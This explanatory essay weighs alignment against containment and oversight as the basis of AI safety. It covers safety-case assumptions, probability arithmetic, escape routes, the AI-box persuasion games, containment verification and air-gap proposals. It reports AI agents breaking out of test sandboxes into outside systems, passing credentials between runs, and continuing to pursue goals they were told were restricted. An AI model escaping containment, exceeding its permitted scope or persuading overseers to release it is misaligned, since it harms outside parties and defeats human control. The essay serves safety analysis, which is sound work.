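# Does AI safety that depends on containment and oversight survive when systems end up outside their intended environment?

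## What it means for safety to depend on containment

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Some of its methods change the system, and others change what surrounds it. A developer can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, or can run it on a computer with no internet connection to keep a dangerous action from affecting anything outside. Companies usually do some of both, but many assurances about their most capable systems are valid only while the controls around those systems work. That dependence has drawn attention since July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models being tested that month got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

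### Safeguards outside and inside the machine

Consider a table saw in a home workshop. A parent who worries about a child's fingers can put a lock on the workshop door, or can buy a saw with a brake that stops the blade the instant it touches skin. While the door stays locked, the child is equally safe either way, and years without an accident would not tell anyone which arrangement was in place. The difference shows on the day someone forgets the lock, or sells the saw to a neighbour. The lock stays behind on the old door and the brake goes with the saw. (The brake is no guarantee either. It can be faulty, and an owner can disable it.)

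Containment means technical limits on what an AI system can reach or affect, such as network isolation and restricted permissions. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a strict form, called isolation, as the claim that the system can influence the world only through a small number of intended channels and that it cannot bring about an unacceptable outcome through those channels. The second part is easy to overlook. A system with no network connection can write software that affects the world when somebody runs it. The paper rates isolation strong on practicality and on the strength it can reach, but weak on scalability, meaning its use with much more powerful systems.

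A sandbox is a computing environment, meant to be sealed off from real systems, in which engineers train or test an AI. The word is also used more broadly. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) find it applied to simulators, virtual copies of physical machines and trials under a regulator's supervision, and they complain that a reviewer can learn little from the shared name about how good the resulting evidence is. A regulator's sandbox sets legal and procedural limits and may not technically isolate the AI at all. Sandboxes also don't cover everything inside the companies that build AI. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in one.

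Oversight means the people, filters and monitoring software that watch a system and can block or stop its actions. Like physical barriers, they are outside the system. But a severed network cable blocks traffic even when nobody is watching, whereas a human reviewer has to be present, notice the problem and act in time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Training puts that propensity into the model's parameters, the millions or billions of learned numbers that determine its output, so, unlike containment, it goes wherever the model goes. Alignment is hard to check because nobody can yet read a large neural network's dispositions from its parameters the way an engineer can read a firewall rule line by line. Developers have to infer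 those dispositions mostly from behaviour.

This matters most for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. An agent with access to a command line can carry out a dangerous step itself, whereas a chatbot's dangerous advice still has to be followed by a person.

### Safe in a given environment

Engineers in older fields define safety in relation to a system's surroundings. Before hazardous equipment enters service, its makers often have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the equipment is safe enough. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, uses the definition in a British defence standard, which requires the argument to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". Without the words "in a given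 environment", the claim would be far stronger, and usually nobody has evidence for it. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but can do real harm in the home of someone who needs care.

The intended environment of an AI system is the setting, users, tools and safeguards that people assumed when they judged it safe. "This system is safe" very often means "this system is safe in its intended environment". In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify claims of this form as a separate type, constraint-based claims, which apply only within stated operating limits.

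Such a claim is legitimate, but E is hard to write down. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that a safety case state what lies inside the assured boundary, what counts as environment and what is out of scope. In its worked example, a firm called RobotCorp uses an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software changes. RobotCorp assures its own configured version of the agent, including the permissions it grants. It treats the underlying model supplied by Google as part of the environment, along with the internet and the law, which the safety argument relies on but does not assure.

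Developers do not always specify this much. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also the tools, memory and guardrails around it. The safety case covered "internal deployment" but did not fully detail which teams would use the model, for what, and under whose oversight. If a safety case does not define E, its readers cannot tell when E has stopped holding.

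E can also change over time. Lee and colleagues note that many AI products run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so the configuration assessed in March may no longer exist in June. The Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance covers a related difficulty, in which a project has to pass a milestone while some of the safety information is still missing. Under that guidance, if the project goes ahead with limits on use, the responsible official should consider how the people concerned will learn of the limits, who will enforce them, and whether several limits might interact badly.

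A mathematical proof of safety can still depend on containment. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) contains a computer-checked model of a deployment in which a monitor stands between an agent and the world. In that model, "safe" means that the monitor is switched on. The theorem shows that if every later change to the system leaves the monitor on, everything the agent does will obey the rules. It does not establish whether someone will switch the monitor off. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes the general point with a payment agent. A proof can establish that every recorded payment stays within budget, but the outside service may still have charged a fee that was never recorded.

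### The arithmetic of a conditional guarantee

The rules of probability split the total risk into a part that arises inside the intended environment and a part that arises outside it. Reading the vertical bar as "given that":

P(harm) = P(harm | E holds) · P(E holds) + P(harm | E fails) · P(E fails)

Suppose two systems never do harm inside E, and E fails 1% of the time. Outside E, system A does harm 50% of the time and system B 1% of the time. A's overall risk is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%, and B's is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. A is fifty times as dangerous as B, but no amount of testing inside E would reveal the difference, because those tests measure only the left-hand term, the risk inside E, which is zero for both.

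By the same calculation, to bring A's risk down to B's level without changing A, its operators would have to cut the chance that E fails from 1% to 0.02%, or one in 5,000. If they can do that, and can show that they have, A's bad behaviour outside E matters no more than B's does now. Under this formula, weaker safeguards inside the system have to be offset by stronger ones outside it, and vice versa.

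Total risk also includes harm done inside E. If both systems also did harm once in a thousand times with every safeguard working, the totals would be about 0.6% for A and 0.11% for B. A's risk would then be between five and six times B's, instead of fifty times, and most of B's risk would come from ordinary operation.

Even if containment rarely fails in a single run, it can be likely to fail at least once over many runs. Suppose it fails in one run out of 10,000. Over n independent runs, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, or about 10% for 1,000 runs and 63% for 10,000. Failures don't always cause harm, and the two systems differ in how often they do. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one harmful failure is about 39% for A and 1% for B. The failure rate is only an illustration, but the number of runs is realistic. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*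 (Raftari, 2026) cites a review at Anthropic that covered 141,006 evaluation sessions. At one failure in 10,000, that many sessions would produce about 14 failures.

That calculation assumes the runs are independent, and real runs often are not. If all 10,000 share one configuration file, and the only danger is an error in that file, the chance of any failure stays at one in 10,000, but an error makes all 10,000 runs fail together. The average number of failures is the same, but the worst case is far worse. Dependence can also raise the chance of failure. Raftari describes how OpenAI's agents passed credentials and techniques between runs that were supposed to be separate, so that one run's discovery made the next failure more likely.

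P(E fails) depends partly on the system, although the two-system example fixes it at 1% for both. An agent that is good at finding security flaws, and persistent in looking for them, makes its own containment less reliable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) raises this concern about whether testing environments can keep pace with the models inside them. A failure rate measured on last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's, even if the containment itself hasn't changed.

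### Three routes out

Loss of containment is any state in which a system can act beyond its intended limits. It is much less serious than the "loss of control" discussed in work on AI catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues use that phrase only for a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. If an agent finds a live internet connection by accident and an engineer shuts it down an hour later, the agent has been out of containment, but nobody has lost control of it in this sense. Usage varies, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that work on the subject often leaves "control" undefined.

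The system may break through the boundary by finding a flaw in what its builders believed was sound, as in OpenAI's July case. The probability depends on the quality of the boundary and also, for the reason just given, on what the system can do and how much its task gives it reason to try.

People may also leave the boundary open, usually through misconfiguration, a human error in setting up a system that leaves it different from what its operators believe. Raftari uses this to distinguish incidents at Anthropic and Google, where test environments had internet access that nobody intended, from the OpenAI case. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also reports a misconfigured sandbox at Meta. A system needs no special skill to get out this way.

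People may also move the system, or remove its safeguards, on purpose. A customer might take a model that its developer tested as a chat assistant and connect it to their company's payment software. A developer might publish a model's parameters, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can run without the original filters. Companies also run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. According to Gold's CNN report *What went wrong*, they often remove a model's internal guardrails in the sandbox to see its full capabilities. Nothing malfunctions in these cases, but for a copy of the system that someone has deliberately taken out of E, P(E fails) is 1. The formula then reduces to P(harm | E fails), which is 50% for one of the two systems above and 1% for the other.

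The routes call for different remedies. Stronger barriers help when a system breaks out, but not when someone has left an opening by mistake. The remedy for that is to check the actual state of the environment while the agent is running, as Raftari recommends. Neither measure helps once the owner has decided to move the system elsewhere. The routes also combine. OpenAI had chosen to run its models with reduced safeguards when they broke through the network controls, so safety depended more on those controls than it would have in an ordinary product.

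### Four views and five questions

People can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about what to do. Some hold that the AI system itself has to be safe, because its own behaviour is the only safeguard that goes everywhere it goes. Others think containment can be relied on. *Containment Verification* (2026) seeks guarantees that hold whatever the model's alignment, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) regards containment as a discipline that any organisation can practise on its own infrastructure. A third group trusts no single safeguard and wants several independent ones, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. Engineers call this defence in depth, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts it as its model. A fourth group thinks developers should withhold any system that would be unsafe outside containment, since sooner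 or later some copy will end up there.

Which of these is most persuasive turns largely on five questions of fact:

- How often do people leave the boundary open by mistake?
- Do organisations under pressure keep the boundary in force?
- What happens when people move systems to settings that nobody designed them for?
- How have AI agents behaved once outside their intended environment?
- Can developers make safe behaviour survive the loss of containment?

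## The view that safety has to lie in the AI system itself

People who hold this view treat containment as at best a supplement to alignment. They expect the boundary around a powerful AI system to fail eventually, and they think how much harm follows will then depend on the system's own dispositions. The people who developed this argument did so before today's AI agents existed, and they mostly had in mind a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Some of the argument's premises therefore fit the agents of 2026 better than others.

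The computer scientist Vernor Vinge made an early version of this argument in 1993, when he wrote that confinement is impractical. He compared the AI to a person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that over some years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would also let the prisoner out.

### The AI-box experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, kept meeting people who thought a superintelligence would be safe on sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. He replied that it would persuade the programmers to let it out. They answered that they could say no, whatever it told them. In 2002 he proposed a test, described on his website, in which he would play the AI in a private chat channel and the sceptic would play the gatekeeper for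 at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not chosen to release him by the end, Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10.

In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced the first two runs to a mailing list. He played the AI, and both gatekeepers let him out. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, when the stake was $20.

For those two runs, the players agreed only to secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol afterwards, and he reports that he had followed the AI player's half of it both times. That half forbids real bribes and threats, and a release obtained by a trick does not count, because the gatekeeper has to let the AI out voluntarily. The gatekeeper may be as illogical as they like and may drop out of character, but has to keep talking. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the rules let the AI player hand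 over an imaginary one and declare that it works, which helps the AI player a good deal.

Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, bringing his total to three releases in five games. Justin Corwin ran 26 trials, with mixed results. According to LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing*, the two series are hard to compare because Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him and had to listen for two hours, whereas Corwin approached his subjects and set no time limit.

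Nobody outside the games knows what persuaded the gatekeepers. The protocol allows the players to reveal only the outcome unless both consent to more, and according to the Alignment Forum, the text of Yudkowsky's games remains unpublished. His reason was that readers of a transcript would say they would never have fallen for that particular argument, and would go on believing that no argument could work on them. But without the transcripts, outsiders can't check whether he kept to his rules, whether the winning argument would work on a trained guard, or whether it depended on the gatekeeper treating the exchange as a game. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

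The AI-box games do count against the claim that no argument could make a gatekeeper open the box. Two people who were confident of this opened it for a human being, and a more persuasive machine would presumably do better. But the games are nearly useless for measuring how often gatekeepers would give in. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. It is also unclear which way the set-up biases the result. The gatekeepers had little to lose, so real guards might be firmer. But a real system could offer real inducements, and it could try them on someone less careful, such as a janitor with a mobile phone, which Yudkowsky's protocol does not allow.

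### Capability control and motivation selection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate its standard vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared an AI developer with an employer who needs a worker to act in his interest. The employer can observe the worker's behavior, but Bostrom thought observation would not be enough for a superintelligence, because a system with bad aims could behave well as long as doing so served those aims. He divided the remaining methods into capability control, which restricts what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which restricts its goals (EA Forum, *Capability control method*).

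According to Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), capability control is supposed to keep people safe whatever the system's motives are, while motivation selection is supposed to give the system motives that are benevolent, or at least not threatening.

Capability control is a wider category than containment. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, it includes four kinds of method:

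- boxing, which limits the system's contact with the outside world;
- incentives, which arrange its surroundings so that cooperation pays;
- stunting, which limits its abilities or its information;
- tripwires, which are tests that shut it down if it crosses some line.

Motivation selection corresponds roughly to alignment. *Superintelligence 14*, from the same reading group, also lists four methods for it. Developers can write values in directly, give the system modest goals that concern only a small part of the world, have it work out what people value, or start with a creature whose motives are already good and make it more intelligent.

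Bostrom recommended capability control only as a supplement, and his chapter ends by asking which combination of methods suits a given situation. Some methods reinforce each other. For example, a box prevents a system from leaving, and modest goals give it no reason to try.

According to the reading group's notes, containment cannot be the whole plan because a boxed superintelligence is not doing most of what it could do. Boxing it therefore resembles slowing down research, since it only delays the danger until a less careful developer builds one without a box. The notes also include the caveat that this may be too pessimistic, because a contained system might still do enough useful work to help people reach a more stable position.

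### The argument in premises

Put together, the case against relying on containment goes as follows.

1. A useful AI system needs channels to the world.
2. Fallible people build and maintain every boundary around it.
3. The boundary has to hold again and again, over many runs, copies and years.
4. Greater capability raises both the chance that the boundary fails and the cost when it does.
5. So containment will at some point fail around a capable system, and what that system does next will decide the outcome.

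**Channels.** Few people would dispute that a useful system needs some output, since a system with none might as well be switched off. Bostrom adds that small, unintended interactions are hard to eliminate even when the main channels are narrow. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, which is about the most favourable case for containment. It finds considerable difficulties even there. People act on the answers, and an oracle with aims of its own could choose its answers for their effect.

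But channels differ greatly in how much information they carry. An oracle that can only answer yes or no conveys one bit per answer, so thirty questions let it choose among about a billion possible messages. That is enough to mislead someone but far too little to transmit a working program. A system that outputs only mathematical proofs, which a separate program then checks, has hardly any opportunity to persuade anyone. The premise is strongest for agents, because customers pay for the channels that make them dangerous, such as a command line, a browser and access to company accounts. A developer who accepted a narrower product could weaken the premise a good deal, but the market might not accept such a product.

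**Fallible people.** The AI-box games are evidence that a system could talk people into releasing it. Someone can also set up a test environment wrongly without anybody noticing, as happened at Anthropic, Google and Meta. Better procedures help with both problems. Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers, all of whom would have to agree to release the system. If each of three members had a 60% chance of giving in, independently of the others, the chance that all three would give in would be about 22%. However, the members would hear much the same arguments, so the true figure could be well above that. Automatic checks don't need people to run them day to day, but people write the checks, and somebody keeps the authority to turn them off.

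Safety that lies in the AI system itself still depends on fallible people, because they train the system. A mistake in training goes into every copy of the model, whereas a mistake in setting up one sandbox usually affects only what runs there. Alignment is therefore exposed to common-cause failure, in which one event disables many safeguards at once, and often more exposed than containment is. Defenders of this view can answer that developers can study one trained model at length before release, while every operator has to maintain containment at every site for as long as the system runs. That is an advantage if the study is reliable, but critics object that nobody can verify learned behaviour well enough.

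**Repetition.** A small chance of failure, repeated often enough, makes failure "at some point" likely only if the chance per attempt does not fall quickly. With a constant 10% chance of failing each year, a boundary has about an 88% chance of failing at least once in twenty years. If operators instead learn from near misses and halve the risk every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that the boundary ever fails is only about 19%.

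The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whom *Superintelligence 13* quotes as a sceptic, counts on this kind of learning. He regards control of AI as an engineering problem in which systems make mistakes and people correct them. This has described many technologies well, but it requires that early mistakes be survivable, that people notice them, and that the contained system not improve faster than its containment.

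**Capability.** A more capable system can clearly do more damage once it is out, but it is less certain that it is also more likely to get out. A system that is better at finding security flaws can find more of them in its own sandbox, and Bostrom warned that a strong AI may infer a great deal from little information. But defenders can also use capable systems to look for those flaws first. A system also needs a reason to try to get out. Bostrom, Carlsmith and others argue that agents with many different goals will have one, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal. Critics dispute this argument, including whether the mathematical theorems offered for it prove enough to support it.

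The premise can hold without that theory. An agent that works persistently at an assigned task has a reason to get past whatever stands in its way, even if it has no desire for power or freedom. The chance of failure therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so operators can lower it by choosing tasks and permissions carefully.

In his review of Bostrom's book, Brian Clegg raised a simpler objection to the whole argument: people can pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. This works if they realise in time that something is wrong and the system is running only where they think it is. A loss of containment puts both conditions in doubt, although both may well hold in an ordinary case, such as when an agent ends up on the internet for an hour.

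### What follows from the premises

Clegg's objection does expose a gap in the last step. After containment fails, the system's behaviour is a large factor in the outcome, but "decides" is too strong, because the outcome also depends on how fast people notice, what they can still shut off, and how well protected the other systems it reaches are.

Containment is also valuable before it fails, because stronger safeguards outside a system can offset weaker ones inside it. This remains true as systems become more capable. Suppose a successor is ten times as likely to get out and does ten times as much damage when it causes harm, so the expected loss per run rises a hundredfold. The developer could cancel the increase by making the system a hundred times less likely to cause harm once it is out, by making containment a hundred times more reliable, or by improving each tenfold. Equal improvements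 in alignment and containment reduce the expected loss by the same factor, so a developer who knows how to improve containment tenfold but has no idea how to do the same for alignment should start with containment.

The chance that a system gets out of containment depends partly on its own conduct. A system that respects its limits will not search for a way past them, and may report one it comes across. Better alignment therefore lowers both the chance of getting out and the chance of harm afterwards, whereas better containment mostly lowers the first. This seems to be the best reason to put alignment first, and it doesn't depend on the assumption that all containment eventually fails.

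The premises also leave open whether anyone can build a reliably aligned system. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith aims to shape an advanced system's motivations well enough to prevent rogue behaviour even where such behaviour could succeed. This standard is demanding because a developer cannot safely create many such situations to see what happens. Carlsmith does not rely on motivation alone, and he planned further essays on controlling the options open to AI systems.

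There are reasons to doubt that the standard can be met. *Superintelligence 14* describes the thesis that human value is fragile, meaning that a nearly correct specification could still produce something almost worthless, just as a phone number with one wrong digit reaches a stranger. How far this is true is controversial, and *Superintelligence 14* asks whether a thousand researchers working for a decade might do much better than the famous failures in fiction. Conitzer, a computer scientist, argues that even if a superintelligence were perfectly willing to obey, people might be unable to give it sensible instructions, because it would probably have options that no human had imagined and that human concepts fit badly. This is less of a worry for today's agents, which mostly work with options that people understand.

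If alignment turns out to be unachievable, the premises would support building less powerful systems or withholding the dangerous ones, since containment would be no stronger than before.

### How this view reads the July 2026 incidents

For someone who already accepted the argument, the OpenAI case confirmed most of it. The models had a task, people had built a flawed boundary, and the models were capable enough to find and use the flaw. On this reading, the flaw matters less than the models' attempt to get past their limits. Engineers can fix one flaw in a sandbox, but a model that looks for ways past its limits will keep doing so in other sandboxes, and eventually where there is no sandbox.

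The usual reply is that these conditions were not ordinary. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and set them offensive hacking tasks to find out how dangerous they could be. If a model attacks computers when its developer tells it to, that is little evidence of what it would do for a customer who asked for help with a spreadsheet. The misconfigured environments at Anthropic and Google fit the reading even less well, since the systems there did not have to break anything.

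This reply is partly right. If a developer has suppressed a model's trained refusals, the model's conduct is poor evidence about whether those refusals would have held, and so about whether alignment can provide the safety this view requires. But the task does not fully explain the models' conduct. A professional hired to test one company's security would not break into another company to help with the job. The models' instructions to attack covered only the exercise, which did not include Hugging Face. An aligned system, in the sense this view requires, would have kept to that limit even with its refusals to hack switched off. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same models, with their trained safeguards intact, an equally hard task in a sealed replica that had a way out, and see whether the models took it.

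## The view that containment can carry the weight

Supporters of this view argue that a trained model's dispositions are hard to check, whereas engineers already know a good deal about how to specify, test and repair ordinary software. So they think that if developers have to guarantee something soon, it should be the environment. They accept that alignment may still be worth pursuing, but don't think the guarantee should depend on it.

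### Why learned behaviour is hard to guarantee

Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent safety tests without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be about 0.03%, since a model with that rate would pass all 10,000 about one time in twenty. Over a million uses, that rate would produce about 300 failures. This estimate assumes that the later uses resemble the tests, which may be false if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

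In *Containment Verification*, Royce Moon and Lav Varshney cite experiments in which deceptive behaviour survived standard safety training, and others in which a model's written reasoning did not faithfully reflect how it reached its answer. They rank guarantees by what they cover. An empirical guarantee covers the cases someone tested, a distributional one covers a stated range of inputs, and a universal one covers everything the system could output. They hold that no method acting on the model itself provides a universal guarantee, because each depends on learned behaviour that nobody can verify.

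This fairly describes current methods, but it doesn't rule out better ones. A model can also be reliable without anyone being able to prove it. A model that misbehaved once in a billion runs would be very safe, but its developer would have no good way to distinguish that rate from one in ten thousand.

A related worry is that a well-behaved agent may still not stop when told to. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, gave agents 900 high-risk tasks, each with an explicit restriction. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept pursuing the restricted goal in 63% of them, and publicly available safety add-ons only lowered that to 58% or 59%. The agent often acknowledged the restriction and carried on. The researchers used adversarial prompting to generate the tasks, so 63% is not an estimate for everyday work, and GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models. But the result suggests that telling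 an agent about a limit is a poor substitute for enforcing it.

### Whether half a fence is worth having

Supporters also argue that partial containment reduces harm, while partial alignment may not. If an agent can reach one customer database instead of ten equally large ones, it can leak at most a tenth of the records. But if the thesis that human value is fragile is correct, a powerful system whose values are nearly right might still produce a terrible outcome.

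How much partial containment helps depends on the kind of limit. Reducing what an agent can reach reduces the possible damage roughly in proportion, but closing nine of ten routes to the internet may achieve almost nothing against an agent that tries them all. Partial alignment can also help in proportion. An agent that ignores its limits in 1% of runs instead of 10% will do about a tenth of the harm, unless it saves its bad behaviour for the occasions that matter most. In both cases, partial measures work well against scattered errors and badly against a system that looks for the remaining gap. Containment still has the advantage of being easier to measure, since an engineer can count the databases an agent can reach.

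### How containment verification works

Some older safeguards work no matter what has gone wrong with the machine they protect. A nuclear reactor's control rods drop under gravity when operators lose active control, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of what raised it. Moon and Varshney propose a five-step method for building an equivalent for AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a program called a framework, which uses the model's output to carry out actions such as opening a file. The framework is ordinary code, so engineers can prove things about it.

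1. The engineers list every type of action that the framework will accept.
2. They treat the model as able to choose any action of those types, in any order. The proof assumes nothing about its training, intelligence or motives.
3. They write a boundary policy, which states the effects the framework may produce. For example, it may read files only from one folder.
4. They prove that a simplified description of the framework obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
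5. They prove that a detailed description of the framework matches the simplified one at every step.

The policy is a statement Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true or false of a single step, where s is the state of the software before the step, a is the action the model chose, e is the resulting event at the boundary and s′ is the state afterwards. If the framework rejects an action, e is an event with no effect. By the theorem, if steps 4 and 5 succeed, Π is true at every step of every run of the detailed description, whatever chooses the actions. The proof is by induction. The two descriptions match at the start, and if they match before a step, they also match after it, so the detailed one never allows anything that the simplified one rules out.

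The theorem is about descriptions, so engineers need a further assumption to apply it to a running agent. This assumption, called effect exclusivity, is that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the framework and appears in the description as an event. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verifies steps 4 and 5, but people have to ensure effect exclusivity themselves. They also have to trust the policy, Dafny and a small piece of code that turns the model's output into actions. The guarantee does not cover faults in the operating system or hardware, or anything that depends on meaning, such as whether the agent is telling the truth.

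Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines with four types of action. Their policy let it read files only inside a workspace folder, call only approved tools and take a limited number of steps. Writing such proofs by hand is slow, so they had Anthropic's Claude models write them. They hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property, because an AI that can see the code might just describe what it already does, including its mistakes. They also checked that Dafny rejected a gutted version of each proof and a version with a planted error.

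They ran this process four times on two small agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. When they gave the finished software both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted ones. This is good evidence that the method works on a very small framework, but not evidence for effect exclusivity. A capable model trying to get out would look for the routes that the framework doesn't cover.

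### How harm can occur while the proof holds

Suppose a travel agency uses an AI agent to read booking files and email hotels. The policy allows emails only to addresses on an approved list, and the agency's engineers have proved that the framework enforces this whatever the model does.

One day the agent emails an approved hotel the agency's entire customer file, including passport numbers. The proof is still correct, because the policy restricted only who could receive emails, not what they contained. The engineers could add a rule that each email may contain only one booking. But they would have to think of it first, and no rule of this kind could establish whether the agent had told the hotel the truth.

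Now suppose the policy is fine, but the installed list is wrong. The engineers reviewed a list of forty hotels. Someone testing a new feature then added an entry that matches any address and copied the test settings to the live server, so the agent can now email anyone. The proof is correct here too, because it shows only that emails go to addresses on whatever list the software loads. If the server also has an old mail program that the agent can start directly, the agent can send emails without using the verified framework.

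Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a policy can fail to capture what its authors intended and that an effect can bypass the framework. Dafny does not detect either kind of gap.

Both have real counterparts. Olson, in *OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face*, describes AI coding tools that didn't break out of their sandboxes directly but got trusted software outside to run code they had written. A policy that covered only activity inside the sandbox would have missed the harm. The wrong list resembles an incident at Anthropic in which models reached real companies from a test environment that Anthropic ran with an outside partner, Irregular. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, the two had a "misunderstanding" about whether the environment had internet access, and the models were told in their prompts that it had none. A proof that assumed no internet access would not have applied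 to the environment Anthropic was using.

### Engineering faults and engineering remedies

Several specialists attributed the July 2026 incidents to poor engineering by the companies. The AI researcher Yann LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did what people had asked of them and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable". In IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology attributed the breach to OpenAI "being maybe a little sloppy" with its evaluations. In the same article, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said that such tests belong in an environment with no internet connection. This is called an air gap, which in its strict form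 means that the test machines have no wired or wireless link to any outside network.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are much more worried about AI than LeCun is, have proposed the same remedy. In an open letter released on 13 October 2026, they and hundreds of others asked organisations to air-gap cyber-capable models by default, at least initially. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries. The letter also proposes an international body that would set standards for containment that permits more access, such as an internet connection, and record containment failures. Organisations would have to report their failures to this body, which would eventually publish them.

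LeCun did not sign the letter, but its signatories partly accept his diagnosis. They describe some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. But they do not think containment is enough. They also ask for more alignment research, and according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), they want the permissions of any connected model to reflect how poorly people can predict its behaviour.

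How much an air gap achieves depends on whether the isolation is logical or physical. dpa-AFX's definition includes logical isolation, in which the cables remain and software settings block the traffic. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* describes the demand as physical disconnection. A wrong setting can defeat logical isolation, as happened in the environment at Anthropic. To breach physical isolation, somebody has to plug in a cable, switch on a wireless link or carry a drive between machines.

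*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, describes a scale that makes a similar distinction, rating the strength of a sandbox control from 0 to 4. At level 1, the contained program can ignore the control. At level 2, the program cannot get around the control from inside, but an operator could still reconfigure the control. At level 3, the core of the operating system enforces the control, and nobody can undo it once it is in force. Level 3 would protect the travel agency from a later change to its settings, but not from a mistake in the original ones.

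The engineering diagnosis is largely right about the incidents so far. A physical air gap would have kept OpenAI's models off the internet whatever flaws they found, and it would have prevented the incidents in which someone left a connection open. The diagnosis is less convincing as a forecast, because nearly every accident looks preventable once investigators have found the fault, and operators have to find the next one before an agent does. Olson points out that a sandbox is itself software and has bugs, and Moon and Varshney cite a flaw in the Linux operating system that went undiscovered for nearly a decade. They are right that a cleverer model cannot defeat a correct proof, but it can still find flaws in the unproved software underneath.

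In *AISN #78*, the Center for AI Safety expects robust containment to take years of security work, while AI capabilities advance much faster. An air gap avoids most of that delay because the technique is old and well understood, but it requires giving up the system's connection to outside networks.

### What isolation costs

The main drawback of isolating tests is that they become less realistic. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that internet access could make evaluations more realistic, at the risk of letting models reach people and systems outside the test. An isolated laboratory can build imitation companies for a model to attack, but this takes work, and the model may detect that they are imitations. The laboratory also needs its own computers to run the model, and local copies of any software and documentation the test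 requires. Each update that staff carry in slightly breaches the isolation. These drawbacks seem bearable for a few dangerous evaluations. In Khaleej Times' *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026), Andrew Lohn, also at Georgetown, compares such environments to biocontainment laboratories. Biologists accept a great deal of inconvenience to work in those laboratories.

An air gap is a much greater sacrifice for products, because it removes most of the channels that customers pay for. Containment for connected agents has to rely on permissions and narrow interfaces, and the guarantee weakens as the interface broadens. It is easy to write rules for Moon and Varshney's four types of action. A command line offers a single type of action, "run this command", but the command can be almost any program. The policy can forbid commands altogether or approve specific ones, but no general method can predict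 everything an arbitrary program will do. If the policy permits all commands, the proof provides almost no assurance.

Companies can instead monitor an agent that is connected to a network. Insurance Journal reports that OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of concerning behaviour by its most capable unreleased models. That would shorten an incident, but an agent can do considerable damage in half an hour, so monitoring gives much weaker assurance than keeping the agent offline.

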